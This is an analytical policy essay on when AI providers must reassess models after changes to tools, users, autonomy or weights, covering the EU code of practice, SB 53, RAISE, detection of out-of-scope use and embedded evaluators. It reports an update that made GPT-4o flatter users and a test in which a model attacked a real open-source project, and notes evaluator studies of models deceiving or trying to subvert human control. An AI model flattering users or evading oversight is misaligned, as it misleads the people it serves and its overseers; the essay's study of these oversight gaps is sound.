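- One of the conditions listed in the report has occurred.
- The model's capabilities, tendencies or affordances have changed materially or will do so, for instance through further training, additional tools or more inference compute.
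- The model's use, or the way companies build it into AI systems, has changed materially or will do so.
- A serious incident or near miss has occurred, involving this model or a similar one.
- New developments, such as much better testing methods, suggest that the assessment was materially inaccurate.

For an update, the provider has to rewrite a document and also go through the full risk assessment again, although it can reuse the parts that still apply. For example, a provider that gives a model access to a command line would have to repeat its hacking tests but could probably keep most of its results on manipulation.

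A provider that deliberately changes a model it sells must finish the assessment and the update before releasing the change. For anything else, such as an incident or a shift in how customers use the model, the provider has a "reasonable amount of time" after finding out to do both.

An incident at one company can also give another a reason to reassess. AISI's July test, in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 attacked a real open-source project, could count as a near miss for any provider with a similar model. The code also covers cases in which the model stays the same but people learn more about it. One example is the scaffold that made GPT-4 Turbo much better at exploiting software flaws. A provider that had relied on the earlier, lower result would have to reassess.

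Providers must also run lighter tests, such as automated ones, at trigger points that they choose and justify. The code suggests defining these points by time, training compute, user access, inference compute or affordances. A provider could, for instance, run a short set of tests each time its number of users doubles.

Even if nothing triggers an update, the provider must send a new report on its most capable models at least every six months. It can skip this if the model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances haven't changed since the last report, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" compared with one it has already assessed.

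The code lists at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for evaluators to run most kinds of test. A company that assessed one change at a time could therefore complete about 12 full assessments a year, and many companies add tools much more often than that. Companies could instead assess a wide range of configurations in advance, as an operating scope would require. The code supports this approach by requiring a safety margin for later improvements and for abilities the tests failed to reveal. But companies would have less work if they decided that most changes aren't material.

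### Models that resemble a tested one

The "similarly safe or safer" exemption is mainly for families of models. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by FAR.AI, gives the example of Anthropic training Opus, Sonnet and Haiku at the same time. Once Anthropic has shown that Opus, the most capable of the three, is safe, and has given Sonnet and Haiku similar safeguards, it has little more to do for those two models.

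A provider has to compare the new model with a "safe reference model" for each systemic risk. The new model qualifies if it meets three conditions:

1. The provider foresees no materially different way in which it could cause the harm.
2. It scores no higher on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error.
3. It has no known differences, for instance in its capabilities, affordances or safeguards, that would foreseeably raise the risk by a material amount.

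The Future of Life Institute's web copy of the code leaves affordances out of the third condition. A new tool could still disqualify a model under that wording, because the provider must also have no other reasonable grounds to think the risk has materially increased.

If the model qualifies, the provider doesn't have to hire outside evaluators before release, give outside researchers free access afterwards, send updates every six months or publish a summary of its report. The provider must still decide whether the model's risks are acceptable.

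### Ten steps of 2%

A provider may disregard minor increases in capability if they don't materially increase the risk. Ten successive increases of 2% compound to about 22% (1.02¹⁰ ≈ 1.22). A series of models could therefore become much more dangerous even if each differs little from its predecessor.

Suppose version 1 of a model completes 40% of 500 hacking tasks, and each later version completes 2% more tasks than the one before. Version 2 then completes 40.8%, and an evaluator would need about 59,000 independent tasks per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Version 11 completes 48.8%, and the original 500 tasks would give the evaluator about the same chance of distinguishing it from version 1. An evaluator who compares every version with version 1 will therefore probably notice the increase, but would learn almost nothing by comparing each version only with the previous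 one.

Under the code, a reference model must either have gone through the full risk assessment, with a Model Report that the AI Office has received, or have been on the market before the code was published. So a provider can't use version 2 as the reference for version 3 merely because version 2 resembled version 1.

This protection depends on what counts as completing the full assessment. Version 2 also goes through an assessment, but without outside evaluators. If that counted as the full assessment, version 2 could become the reference for version 3, and so on, and no outsider would have to test any model after the first. The stricter reading, that version 2 has not completed the full assessment, seems better. If a reference model loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or to complete the "exempted and/or reduced parts" of the assessment for the models that relied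 on it. That wording implies that an assessment without those parts is incomplete.

Models from before July 2025 can serve as references even if they never had a full assessment. This matters little at the frontier, where a new flagship model will usually score far higher, but it could matter more for small, cheap models. Even then, the reference model stays the same, so the increases can't compound.

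Small changes can also accumulate in a single product. A provider might add a browser in March, connect private files in May and remove an approval step in July. Each change could seem minor, but by July the agent has the combination that Meta's Rule of Two forbids without supervision. Under Measure 7.6, the test is whether the original justification still holds, so these changes should count together. That requires someone to keep track of them. The code requires a changelog when a provider updates its report, but a provider that judges each change too small for an update may never write one. It would be safer to compare every change with the last fully assessed configuration as well as the current one.

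The same thing can happen between companies. Some company frameworks contain "marginal-risk" clauses, which cover cases where a provider considers accepting more risk because its competitors are deploying potentially unsafe systems. If each company takes the riskiest rival as its standard, risk can keep rising even if no company takes a large step. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports that the AI Office told signatories in July to use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards.

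### Triggers in companies' own policies

OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to meet both the EU's code and California's law. In it, OpenAI promises to update a Model Report on the same general grounds as the code, but its examples are narrower: a material change in capabilities through further training, a use or an integration into OpenAI's own systems that materially increases risk, and a serious incident. The framework doesn't name additional tools or inference compute, and it leaves out near misses and incidents involving other companies' models.

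These are only examples, so a new tool that clearly undermined OpenAI's reasoning would still require an update. But an employee deciding whether a product change needs a review will probably look at the examples first. A higher token limit doesn't resemble any of them, although larger token budgets have helped models solve more hacking tasks.

OpenAI's version of the six-monthly rule is also weaker. The code allows a provider to skip an update if capabilities, tendencies and affordances "have not changed". OpenAI considers an update unnecessary if capabilities "have not materially changed". If OpenAI gave a model a browser and the model's capabilities stayed the same, the code would require an update but OpenAI's wording would not. Small improvements can't accumulate indefinitely without triggering an update under OpenAI's rule, because it compares the model with the last update.

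OpenAI names two possible triggers for lighter tests: the release of an updated model, and a reason to believe that the risk may have materially changed. Neither is defined by a number. The published framework is a summary, so the version OpenAI gives the AI Office may have more precise triggers.

Some earlier company policies set numerical thresholds for a new assessment. In October 2024, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy called for a comprehensive assessment once a model had at least four times the "effective compute" (training compute adjusted for better training methods) of the last one assessed. It also required an assessment once six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements in eliciting the model's abilities had accumulated. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for an evaluation at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after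 every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

Anthropic and Google have since revised their policies, and as signatories they have also committed themselves to the code's triggers. But the 2024 numbers had an advantage over the word "material", because an outsider who knew the compute figures and dates could check them. A time limit also keeps small changes from accumulating indefinitely without a new assessment, and nobody has to judge each one. However, a dangerous tool might arrive on the first day of a six-month period and go unassessed until the end.

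### Substantial modification in the AI Act

The AI Act separately requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system, such as software that ranks job applicants, undergoes a "substantial modification". This assessment checks whether the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. A modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original assessment, and it either affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

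Suppose a company sells a program that ranks job applicants and keeps learning from new applications. If the original assessment describes how the program will learn and how its performance may change, that learning isn't a substantial modification. Later letting the program reject applicants with no person involved could well be a substantial modification, because the Act requires people to be able to oversee the system. Using the program to choose which employees to dismiss would change its purpose.

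This rule lets a provider get a range of future changes assessed at the start, much as an operating scope would. Under the same rule, an employer that bought the program takes on the provider's duties if it makes a substantial modification and the program remains high-risk.

A general assistant with no high-risk purpose has no conformity assessment to repeat, so its provider can give it an email account, a browser and a payment card without making a "substantial modification" in this sense. The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models and the code then have to cover those changes.

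### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, whose text is in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Before or when deploying a new model, or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one, these developers must publish a transparency report that includes the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk.

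SB 53 requires a developer to publish a new report when it substantially modifies a model. Any new testing depends on the developer's own safety framework. The law doesn't define "substantially modified", but it requires a large developer's framework to describe how the developer decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report.

It's unclear whether adding a browser or raising the token limit could require a new assessment. The law's rule for counting training compute lists fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications", which suggests that a modification means a change to the weights. But the law defines an AI model as an "engineered or machine-based system", which could include a scaffold. A developer can choose the narrower meaning in its framework, which it must then follow. It can also change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version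 and a justification within 30 days.

Under SB 53, a new use alone doesn't require a new transparency report. A developer could release a model for office work and, a year later, advertise the unchanged model for medical advice without publishing another report, even though the published list of intended uses would be out of date.

The law does have one trigger based on time. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. This requirement is useful because a company can give its employees a new model, with more tools and fewer safeguards, months before any customer sees it.

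New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 (The Paypers, November 2026), also requires a report for a substantially modified model. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that a developer's framework must address when a modification is substantial enough to require one. The Act does not cover companies that only deploy other developers' models or build applications on them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A hospital, for example, could connect another company's frontier model to its prescription system without any duty under the Act.

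New York may eventually define a substantial modification more precisely than California does. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* notes that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can adopt rules to implement the law. The office could specify which new tools or how much further training makes a modification substantial.

Morrison Foerster reported in July 2026 that Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. An auditor could then review the year's small changes, including any the developer had considered too minor to report.

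### What the rules cover

The rules differ most on changes that leave the weights alone:

| Change | EU code of practice | OpenAI's framework | AI Act, high-risk systems only | SB 53 and RAISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New intended use | Named, if material | Named, if it materially increases risk | Named, if unplanned | No trigger |
| More or different users | A listed source of risk and a possible trigger for lighter tests | Not named | Only if it affects compliance or purpose | No trigger |
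| New tools | Named, if material | Only as part of OpenAI's own systems | Only if they affect compliance or purpose | Unclear; the developer sets the criteria |
| More autonomy | A listed source of risk | Not named | If it weakens required human oversight | Unclear; the developer sets the criteria |
| Further training | Named, if material | Named, if material | Only if it affects compliance or purpose | If "substantial" |
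| New scaffold | Covered as an integration | Only as part of OpenAI's own systems | Only if it affects compliance or purpose | Unclear; the developer sets the criteria |
| More inference compute | Named, if material | Not named | Only if it affects compliance or purpose | Unclear; the developer sets the criteria |

The code's wording is broad enough to cover a change in any dimension if the provider makes it. Its list of risk sources includes the level of human oversight and the number of business customers and end users. However, the code doesn't set a number of users at which a new assessment is due, so reassessing a fast-growing service depends on the provider noticing that its use has "materially" changed.

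The largest gap is in changes made by people other than the model's provider. If many programmers stopped reading their agents' requests before approving them, a provider might call this a material change in use, but no rule requires it to measure how carefully users review requests. If a company connects a model to its bank account, the provider is expected under the code to have considered reasonably foreseeable systems of that kind, but the company has no duty to reassess under the code, SB 53 or RAISE. Someone who fine-tunes an open-weight model will nearly always use less compute than the EU's one-third threshold.

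These rules also don't cover many ordinary harms. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A chatbot that wrongly reassures people with chest pain might contribute to hundreds of deaths in separate incidents and never meet that definition. The EU's code is broader, since providers must consider risks to public health when they look for systemic risks. But the four risks that every provider must assess are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large-scale hacking and harmful manipulation.

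### Who decides what is "material"

The company usually makes the first decision about whether a change requires a new assessment. The code's glossary doesn't define "material". The provider decides whether a new tool undermines its justification, and the AI Office, which can impose fines, can disagree later. Under SB 53, the developer writes and applies the criteria. Under the AI Act, the provider of hiring software normally carries out the conformity assessment itself.

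There are good reasons to let the company judge first whether a change requires a new assessment, since it has the test results and usage data and knows what it plans to release next. A fixed legal threshold would be easier to check but could miss important changes, as the one-third compute rule does.

The company decides whether a change is material, and it loses money if it finds that one is, because it has to delay the release while it completes an assessment. The code tries to limit this conflict of interest. A company can show that it has divided responsibilities properly by, among other things, having its risk process monitored by a senior manager who isn't also in charge of research or products, though that manager still works for a company that wants to release the feature.

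The code already offers a way to make the decision earlier. If one of the conditions listed under Measure 7.2 occurs, this is itself a ground for an update under Measure 7.6. A provider can therefore define a material change in its first report, before it has a particular feature to release. The conditions would have to be specific, for example:

| Vague condition | Condition that another person could check |
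|---|---|
| Hacking ability increases significantly | The model's score on 500 fixed tasks rises more than five percentage points above its score in the last full assessment |
| The model gets much broader access | Any new tool can send money or data to outsiders |
| Customers use far more compute | A customer can spend more than 50 million tokens on one task or run agents in teams |
| Human oversight declines | Reviewers block fewer than 85% of a standard set of dangerous commands |

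The code doesn't require this much precision, and a provider that wants flexibility has a reason to prefer the vague versions. The AI Office sees the full report and could press for more precise ones. Outsiders may find the precision harder to judge, because a provider has to publish a summary at most and can leave out commercially sensitive details.

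## Who could notice an expansion

A condition such as "no customer may use more than 50 million tokens on one task" is useful only if somebody can see how many tokens a customer uses on each task. Whoever makes a change usually knows about it, but the provider and the assessor who accepted the risk may not.

### What each party can see

Suppose an insurer builds a claims assistant on OpenAI's model, and an assessor accepts it only for the insurer's own staff to use in summarising claims. In March the insurer opens the assistant to policyholders. In April it adds a tool that pays claims, and in May it stops asking an employee to approve payments under $500.

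OpenAI could notice the payment tool, because the model receives a description of it. OpenAI might guess that policyholders are now using the model, since they write differently from claims staff, but it sees only one business account, not the people using it. The May change is almost invisible to OpenAI, because the model requests a payment exactly as before and the insurer's software now makes it without waiting for anyone. At most, OpenAI could see that confirmations come back in one second instead of ten minutes.

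| Party | Can usually see | Usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Provider (OpenAI) | Text in and out, tool descriptions, tokens, its own weights and filters | Who the insurer's users are, whether anyone approves payments |
| Cloud host | Computing hours and network traffic, and the text if it runs the model as a service | Purpose, approval steps |
| Insurer | Its users, tools, approval settings and scaffold | Changes to OpenAI's weights and filters |
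| User | Their own purpose, and how carefully they read | Nearly everything else |
| Outside auditor | Whatever the contract allows, often on one date | Later changes |
| Regulator | Company reports, complaints, and records it can demand | Daily use |

*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) makes a similar comparison and concludes that no single party has complete visibility. Internal teams have the deepest technical access, but outside researchers and users often see behaviour that controlled tests don't produce. The paper doesn't separate the model's provider from a company that builds on the model. That distinction matters a lot for an operating scope, because the insurer controls four of the dimensions and OpenAI controls the weights. A provider that also runs the scaffold sees much more, which is how Anthropic could measure autonomy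 in Claude Code.

Some arrangements reduce even this partial view. Certain business contracts bar the provider from keeping the text after the model answers. The provider can still check each request as it arrives and count the tokens, but if it learns of a new kind of misuse, it can't search past sessions for it. Nor can it easily connect the parts of a task that a customer has split between sessions. If a customer runs the model on its own isolated network, the provider sees only what the customer agrees to report.

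With open weights, the provider sees nothing. A cloud company may notice a thousand chips running at full load for a month, which could suggest training, but not what the customer is training the model to do. The insurer would still benefit from open weights in one way, because nobody else could change its copy of the model.

### Studying use without reading every conversation

People can't read a billion conversations, and most users wouldn't want them to. In December 2024 Anthropic introduced a system called Clio, which has a model do the reading:

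1. The model notes a few features of each conversation, such as its topic and the task.
2. Software groups conversations with similar notes.
3. The model writes a title and summary for each group, leaving out private details.
4. The model arranges the groups into a hierarchy that analysts can browse.

Analysts see only the groups, not the conversations, and Clio hides any group below a minimum size. Anthropic first applied Clio to a million conversations with Claude. In a test on artificial conversations whose topics Anthropic already knew, Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. Anthropic has since used Clio for regular reports on how people use Claude at work.

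Such a system is good at showing that a model's overall use has changed. If conversations about symptoms rose from 2% to 6% of the total in a year, a provider that had approved the model for office work would have a clear reason to reassess it. A large group of conversations titled "rank applicants for a warehouse job" would be evidence that recruiters use an assistant whose provider never listed hiring as a purpose.

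Summaries of conversations don't reliably show why someone is asking. A request to rank job applicants might come from a recruiter who will reject the bottom half, or from a teacher preparing an exercise with invented CVs. Business use is even harder to interpret, because customers' software may send one step of a task at a time. Rare uses can also be missed, because a group of conversations must reach a minimum size to appear. If the minimum is 1,000 conversations, a dangerous use with 100 will stay hidden however accurate the summaries are.

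### One hundred sessions in a million

To find rare out-of-scope sessions, a provider needs a detector that checks every session. Suppose 100 of a million sessions are out of scope, and the detector catches 99% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

| | Out of scope | In scope | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |
| Alerts | 99 | 9,999 | 10,098 |

The detector misses one of the 100 out-of-scope sessions, but fewer than 1% of its alerts are correct. If the provider automatically closed every flagged account, it would punish about 101 innocent customers for each one who had left the scope. If employees instead reviewed each alert for five minutes, they would need about 840 hours, or 21 working weeks. For half the alerts to be correct, the detector would have to wrongly flag no more than about one in 10,000 ordinary sessions.

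A second detector with the same error rates would leave about 98 true alerts and 100 false ones if the two detectors' mistakes were independent. They probably won't be, since a security researcher's legitimate exploit will look suspicious to both. Automatic enforcement is therefore reasonable only if a mistake does the customer little harm. Passing a question to a less capable model, as Fable's safeguards do, harms the customer much less than closing their account. When Anthropic introduced Clio, it said it didn't use the output for automatic enforcement, because Clio might flag harmless conversations.

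A provider could instead watch for a sudden rise in the total number of alerts. With a million sessions, that total typically varies by about 100 through chance alone. If the number of out-of-scope sessions doubled from 100 to 200, the detector would raise only 98 more alerts, too few to distinguish from chance. A tenfold increase would add about 880 alerts and be obvious. With more sessions, the provider could detect smaller changes, but only if the detector's error rate stayed fixed. If it wrongly flagged 1.01% of ordinary sessions instead of 1%, perhaps because of a new slang term, the total would rise by about as much as if out-of-scope sessions had doubled.

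Checking a random sample of alerts by hand avoids this problem. Among 5,000 sampled alerts, reviewers would find about 49 true ones at first and 97 after the doubling. A sample of the same size would be enough for a billion sessions, so the reviewers' workload needn't grow with the service.

Most expansions in a product like the insurer's are much easier to detect than these figures suggest, because they affect many sessions from one account. A customer with 1,000 ordinary sessions a day would trigger about ten false alerts. If a tenth of its sessions moved outside the scope, it would trigger about 108 alerts in total, and the provider could ask that customer what had changed. A company whose ordinary work resembles a violation would still trigger alerts every day, so the provider should compare each customer with its own past as well as with other customers.

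Some breaches, such as a new tool or too many tokens, need no statistical detector. Detection is difficult when the provider has to infer something from text, such as the user's age or purpose.

### When the model changes under the same name

When OpenAI changes the model, nothing in the insurer's own software changes, so its staff have no reason to repeat any tests.

*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) measured how long test results stay accurate in this situation. In the experiment, language models played a venture capital investor. Each model read the same start-up pitch, with the founder's name and university varied, and decided whether to invest and how much. There were 216 founders, covering every combination of two genders, six origins, three names for each gender and origin, two levels of university and three countries. Each model judged every founder 25 times. Facchini ran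 the experiment in September 2025, in September 2026 and again five weeks later, with 248,400 calls in total.

Of the four models in the first round, only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available in the same way a year later. Within nine months, Google and Mistral had shut theirs down, and the hosting company Together AI had withdrawn DeepSeek's from the service Facchini used.

GPT-4.1 had the same name and received the same prompts in 2025 and 2026, but its preferences differed. In 2025 it gave founders from elite universities €16,950 more on average than other founders, and in 2026 the gap was €12,966. A preference for French names over white American ones disappeared. The nine effects that Facchini measured changed significantly when tested together, although no individual change passed the strictest test. The 2025 responses don't record which version of the model produced them, so the experiment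 can't show what OpenAI changed, if anything.

The quickest that a test result went out of date was 24 days. Facchini tested Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash on 14 September 2026, and on 8 October Google began sending requests for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google announced this in its changelog, but a customer who looked only at the model's answers would not have known. By comparison, New York City lets employers rely on a bias audit of hiring software for up to a year.

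The bias persisted long after the evidence about any one model was out of date. Founders from elite universities got more money in all 16 runs on the original pitch, across five providers. But the form of the bias could change. When DeepSeek's new model replaced the old one, the gap in the share of founders who got any money rose from 7 to 33 percentage points. The gap in the amounts that funded founders received fell from €30,435 to €9,403, so an auditor who checked only the amounts would have reported an improvement.

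Facchini also compared the notice that companies promise before retiring a model with the notice they gave:

| Company | Stated minimum | Notice given |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Six months | Three months (GPT-4.1) |
| Mistral | Six months | Three months (Mistral Large 2411) |
| Anthropic | 60 days | No retirement to compare |
| Google | None for stable models | Three and a half months (Gemini 2.0 Flash) |
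| Together AI | Two to three weeks | A removal date only (DeepSeek-V3.1) |

Both companies that promised six months' notice gave three. OpenAI's policy allows a shorter period for safety or legal reasons, but OpenAI didn't give a reason. None of the contracts guarantees that a model will stay the same, and companies can edit the web pages that state their notice periods.

This is one experiment on one task, and Facchini developed most of the hypotheses after collecting the first two rounds of data. But the retirements and notice periods don't depend on the statistics, and they show that a yearly audit can describe a model nobody can use any more.

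Facchini recommends that every response identify the exact model version, and that a retirement notice or redirect trigger a new audit. The insurer could also repeat a fixed set of tests itself. This would catch large changes with few calls, but small changes take many more to detect. With 5,400 calls per round, Facchini could reliably detect a change of about a tenth of a standard deviation in the university effect. A nightly test with a tenth as many calls would reliably detect only changes at least about three times as large.

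Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, think that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that auditors state the conditions under which each conclusion holds, and that a conclusion be withdrawn automatically if any of its conditions stops holding. Software would monitor what changes quickly, such as the model's responses. Auditors would return after a major release or incident, and would periodically review what changes more slowly, such as how the company makes decisions. This approach would suit an operating scope well, because the stated conditions could be the permitted configurations.

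### An update that flattered its users

Even the provider may not notice how an update has changed its model's behaviour. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people and agreed with them too readily. It endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

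OpenAI had tested the update before release. The update did well on the standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for flattery, and the company released the update because of the good test and trial results. In its account the following month, OpenAI called this the wrong decision.

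The trial was poorly suited to finding this fault, because people often like flattery. A larger trial would have measured the same preference more precisely. The training had a similar weakness, because OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI concluded that this reward had weakened the main signal limiting flattery. The update also combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone.

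Users noticed within days, although they couldn't see the weights and OpenAI hadn't announced the update in advance. It helped that there were many of them and that the fault was visible in ordinary conversation. They would be much less likely to notice a model that had become slightly worse at spotting a dangerous drug interaction, since few patients know the right answer.

OpenAI's expert testers had noticed too, but the company gave their impression less weight than the scores. When testers suspect a change like this but can't yet measure it, a scope should therefore let them delay the release, at least until somebody has written a test for it.

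### Evaluators inside the companies

Since October 2026, outside evaluators have begun working inside the leading AI companies, where they can see some changes before the public does. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why testing the finished model isn't enough. A company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover everywhere the model runs.

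Anthropic has gone furthest, announcing "employee-like access" for a team from the nonprofit METR in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees have company equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, as Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, but it can remove non-public information from what they publish.

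METR questioned one of Anthropic's judgements about a threshold after Anthropic gave it a private version of the August risk report and other internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. An outsider with only the public report would have had much less evidence for disputing Anthropic's judgement.

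Readers can't fully check METR's work either. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk, disclose the redactions and describe how they affected its findings. This is much better than an unexplained gap, but readers have to trust METR's interpretation of evidence that, by METR's own account, often had several plausible explanations.

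A committee of the UK Parliament asked Anthropic for the full report. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused in a letter of 4 December because the missing information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. That seems a reasonable compromise, since Anthropic can share the information with those who oversee the industry and still keep it from competitors.

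OpenAI announced its own programme in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. The terms that two of the evaluators have published support this. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe access to selected material for a limited time:

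| | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Subject | Whether models try to subvert people's control of them | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception |
| Models | Selected released and unreleased models, including versions from during training | A handful, including at least one for internal use only |
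| Publication | Two reports | One report, with no results on internal-only models |

OpenAI can ask both to remove confidential information, and both can explain publicly how the removals affected their conclusions. Apollo Research's terms, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, don't let OpenAI remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. But if an employee tells Apollo Research something important, Apollo Research can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. This could matter for a scope expansion, which an employee might mention in conversation before anyone documents it.

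The ban on publishing results about internal-only models has a similar effect. Suppose OpenAI gave its employees an unreleased model with wider access to its servers, and Transluce found that the model deceived people in tests. Transluce could report this to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the complete findings. It could not tell the public.

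Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot because nobody forced OpenAI to run it, but argues that it falls short of Altman's promise. Transluce calls the access "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce hopes for a broader assessment in early 2027 and will publish which requests for further access OpenAI approved or declined.

OpenAI's first assessments focus on training and internal use. For example, METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will study what happens inside models as they train. These evaluators may well notice if a new model tries to avoid monitoring, but they are unlikely to notice if an insurer stops approving payments, because that change happens in the insurer's software.

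## Who could stop an expansion

Even if OpenAI learned that the insurer had stopped requiring approval for small payments, it couldn't restore the approval step, because that step is in the insurer's software. OpenAI could close the account or enforce a contract that required approval. A regulator could order the insurer to restore the step, if a law covered it. Each of these could be a gate, a point where an expansion can't proceed until someone meets a condition.

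### Software, contracts and law

A software limit applies to every customer at all times, whether or not they intend to obey it, but it can act only on what the software can detect. A contract can cover things no program can check, such as whether an employee reads each payment request, but it does little until somebody discovers a breach. Law can also bind people who never signed anything, including those who download open weights, but it is usually the slowest of the three.

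| Dimension | Software | Contract | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Only if the product ends in an action that software can check | Bans on named uses | Duties for named uses, such as ranking job applicants |
| Users | Log-ins, age checks, caps on numbers | Bans on resale | Age limits, duties tied to a service's size |
| Tools | Strong for tools the provider runs | Rules for tools the customer runs | Mainly the provider's duty to reassess |
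| Autonomy | Approval steps, for whoever runs the scaffold | A promise that people will review actions | Human oversight of high-risk systems |
| Weights | Strong if the provider keeps them, none if it publishes them | Licence terms | Duties for large modifications |
| Scaffold | Strong if the provider runs it | A list of permitted software | Mainly the provider's duty to reassess |
| Inference compute | Token limits for each account | Bans on splitting work between accounts | Mainly the provider's duty to reassess |

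Software is the best way to restrict compute and any weights that the provider keeps. Autonomy is the hardest dimension for a provider to limit in a customer's product, because the provider has to rely on the customer's promise.

### How a provider blocks a configuration

Suppose OpenAI wants to keep the insurer's assistant as the assessor accepted it, with only staff using it and only to summarise claims.

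OpenAI can start with permissions. Every request carries a key that identifies the account, and OpenAI's servers can reject a request for a model, tool or fine-tuning job that the account isn't allowed to use. This works well for tools that OpenAI runs, such as its web search. For the insurer's tools, OpenAI sees only the name and description that the insurer supplies, so a payment tool called "update claim record" might get through.

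A rate limit caps the requests or tokens an account can use in a given period. If 200 employees each summarise 30 claims a day, at 10,000 tokens a claim, they use 60 million tokens. A daily limit of 80 million would hardly affect them, but it would soon stop an assistant that was also serving 100,000 policyholders. OpenAI could therefore block that expansion without knowing who the users are. The limit wouldn't stop the insurer from adding a payment tool, which needs very few tokens.

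OpenAI can release its own new features in stages, turning each one on for 1% of accounts and widening access if nothing goes wrong. A fault that affects one session in 10,000 has a 95% chance of occurring at least once in 30,000 sessions. A service with a million sessions a day would reach that number in three days at the 1% stage. But somebody still has to recognise the fault, and three days is too short to see whether a teenager is becoming dependent on a chatbot.

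Suspending the account would stop everything at once. Staff could no longer summarise claims, and sick policyholders might wait longer for their money. OpenAI would probably hesitate to suspend a large customer over a change that hadn't hurt anyone yet, and the insurer could move to another provider.

### Anthropic and OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an open-source scaffold that can run agents around the clock. Many people ran it on flat-rate Claude subscriptions, which start at $20 a month. On 4 April 2026, Anthropic stopped Pro and Max subscribers from using their plans this way, and The Next Web (2026) reported that some users' costs could rise as much as fiftyfold.

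Anthropic had not banned OpenClaw. According to Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026), customers could still connect it to the same Claude models if they paid for what they used. Anthropic's Boris Cherny gave limited capacity as the reason. The company had already introduced five-hour session caps for busy times.

The episode shows that a provider can restrict a scaffold even when it runs on the customer's computer. As a safety measure, though, this restriction would have been weak, because anyone willing to pay could run the same agent with the same tools, and nobody had to test it first. A higher price probably reduces how long most people leave their agents running, but it is much less likely to stop a well-funded attacker.

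Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw and had joined OpenAI, shared workarounds, and some users looked into running models on their own machines. Less than six weeks later, Anthropic let subscriptions power outside agent tools again, but metered that use separately, with a monthly credit. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) reports that customers also criticised the new limits, while OpenAI offered new business customers two free months of Codex. A provider that restricted agents for safety would face the same competition unless its rivals had to impose a similar limit.

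### Changes the FDA approves in advance

Companies may find a gate easier to accept if they know beforehand what they must do to pass it. US medical device law offers this through the predetermined change control plan, which Congress added in December 2022. Normally, a device maker must apply to the FDA again before making a significant change. With a plan, the FDA reviews certain future changes when it reviews the device.

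Suppose a company sells software that looks for strokes on brain scans, and wants to retrain it as more hospitals supply data. Under the FDA's guidance, its plan would have three parts:

- **A description of the modifications.** The company will retrain the software on scans from two more makes of scanner.
- **A modification protocol.** This says how the company will collect data, retrain, test and release. For instance, each new version must find at least 92% of the strokes in 2,000 scans it hasn't seen before.
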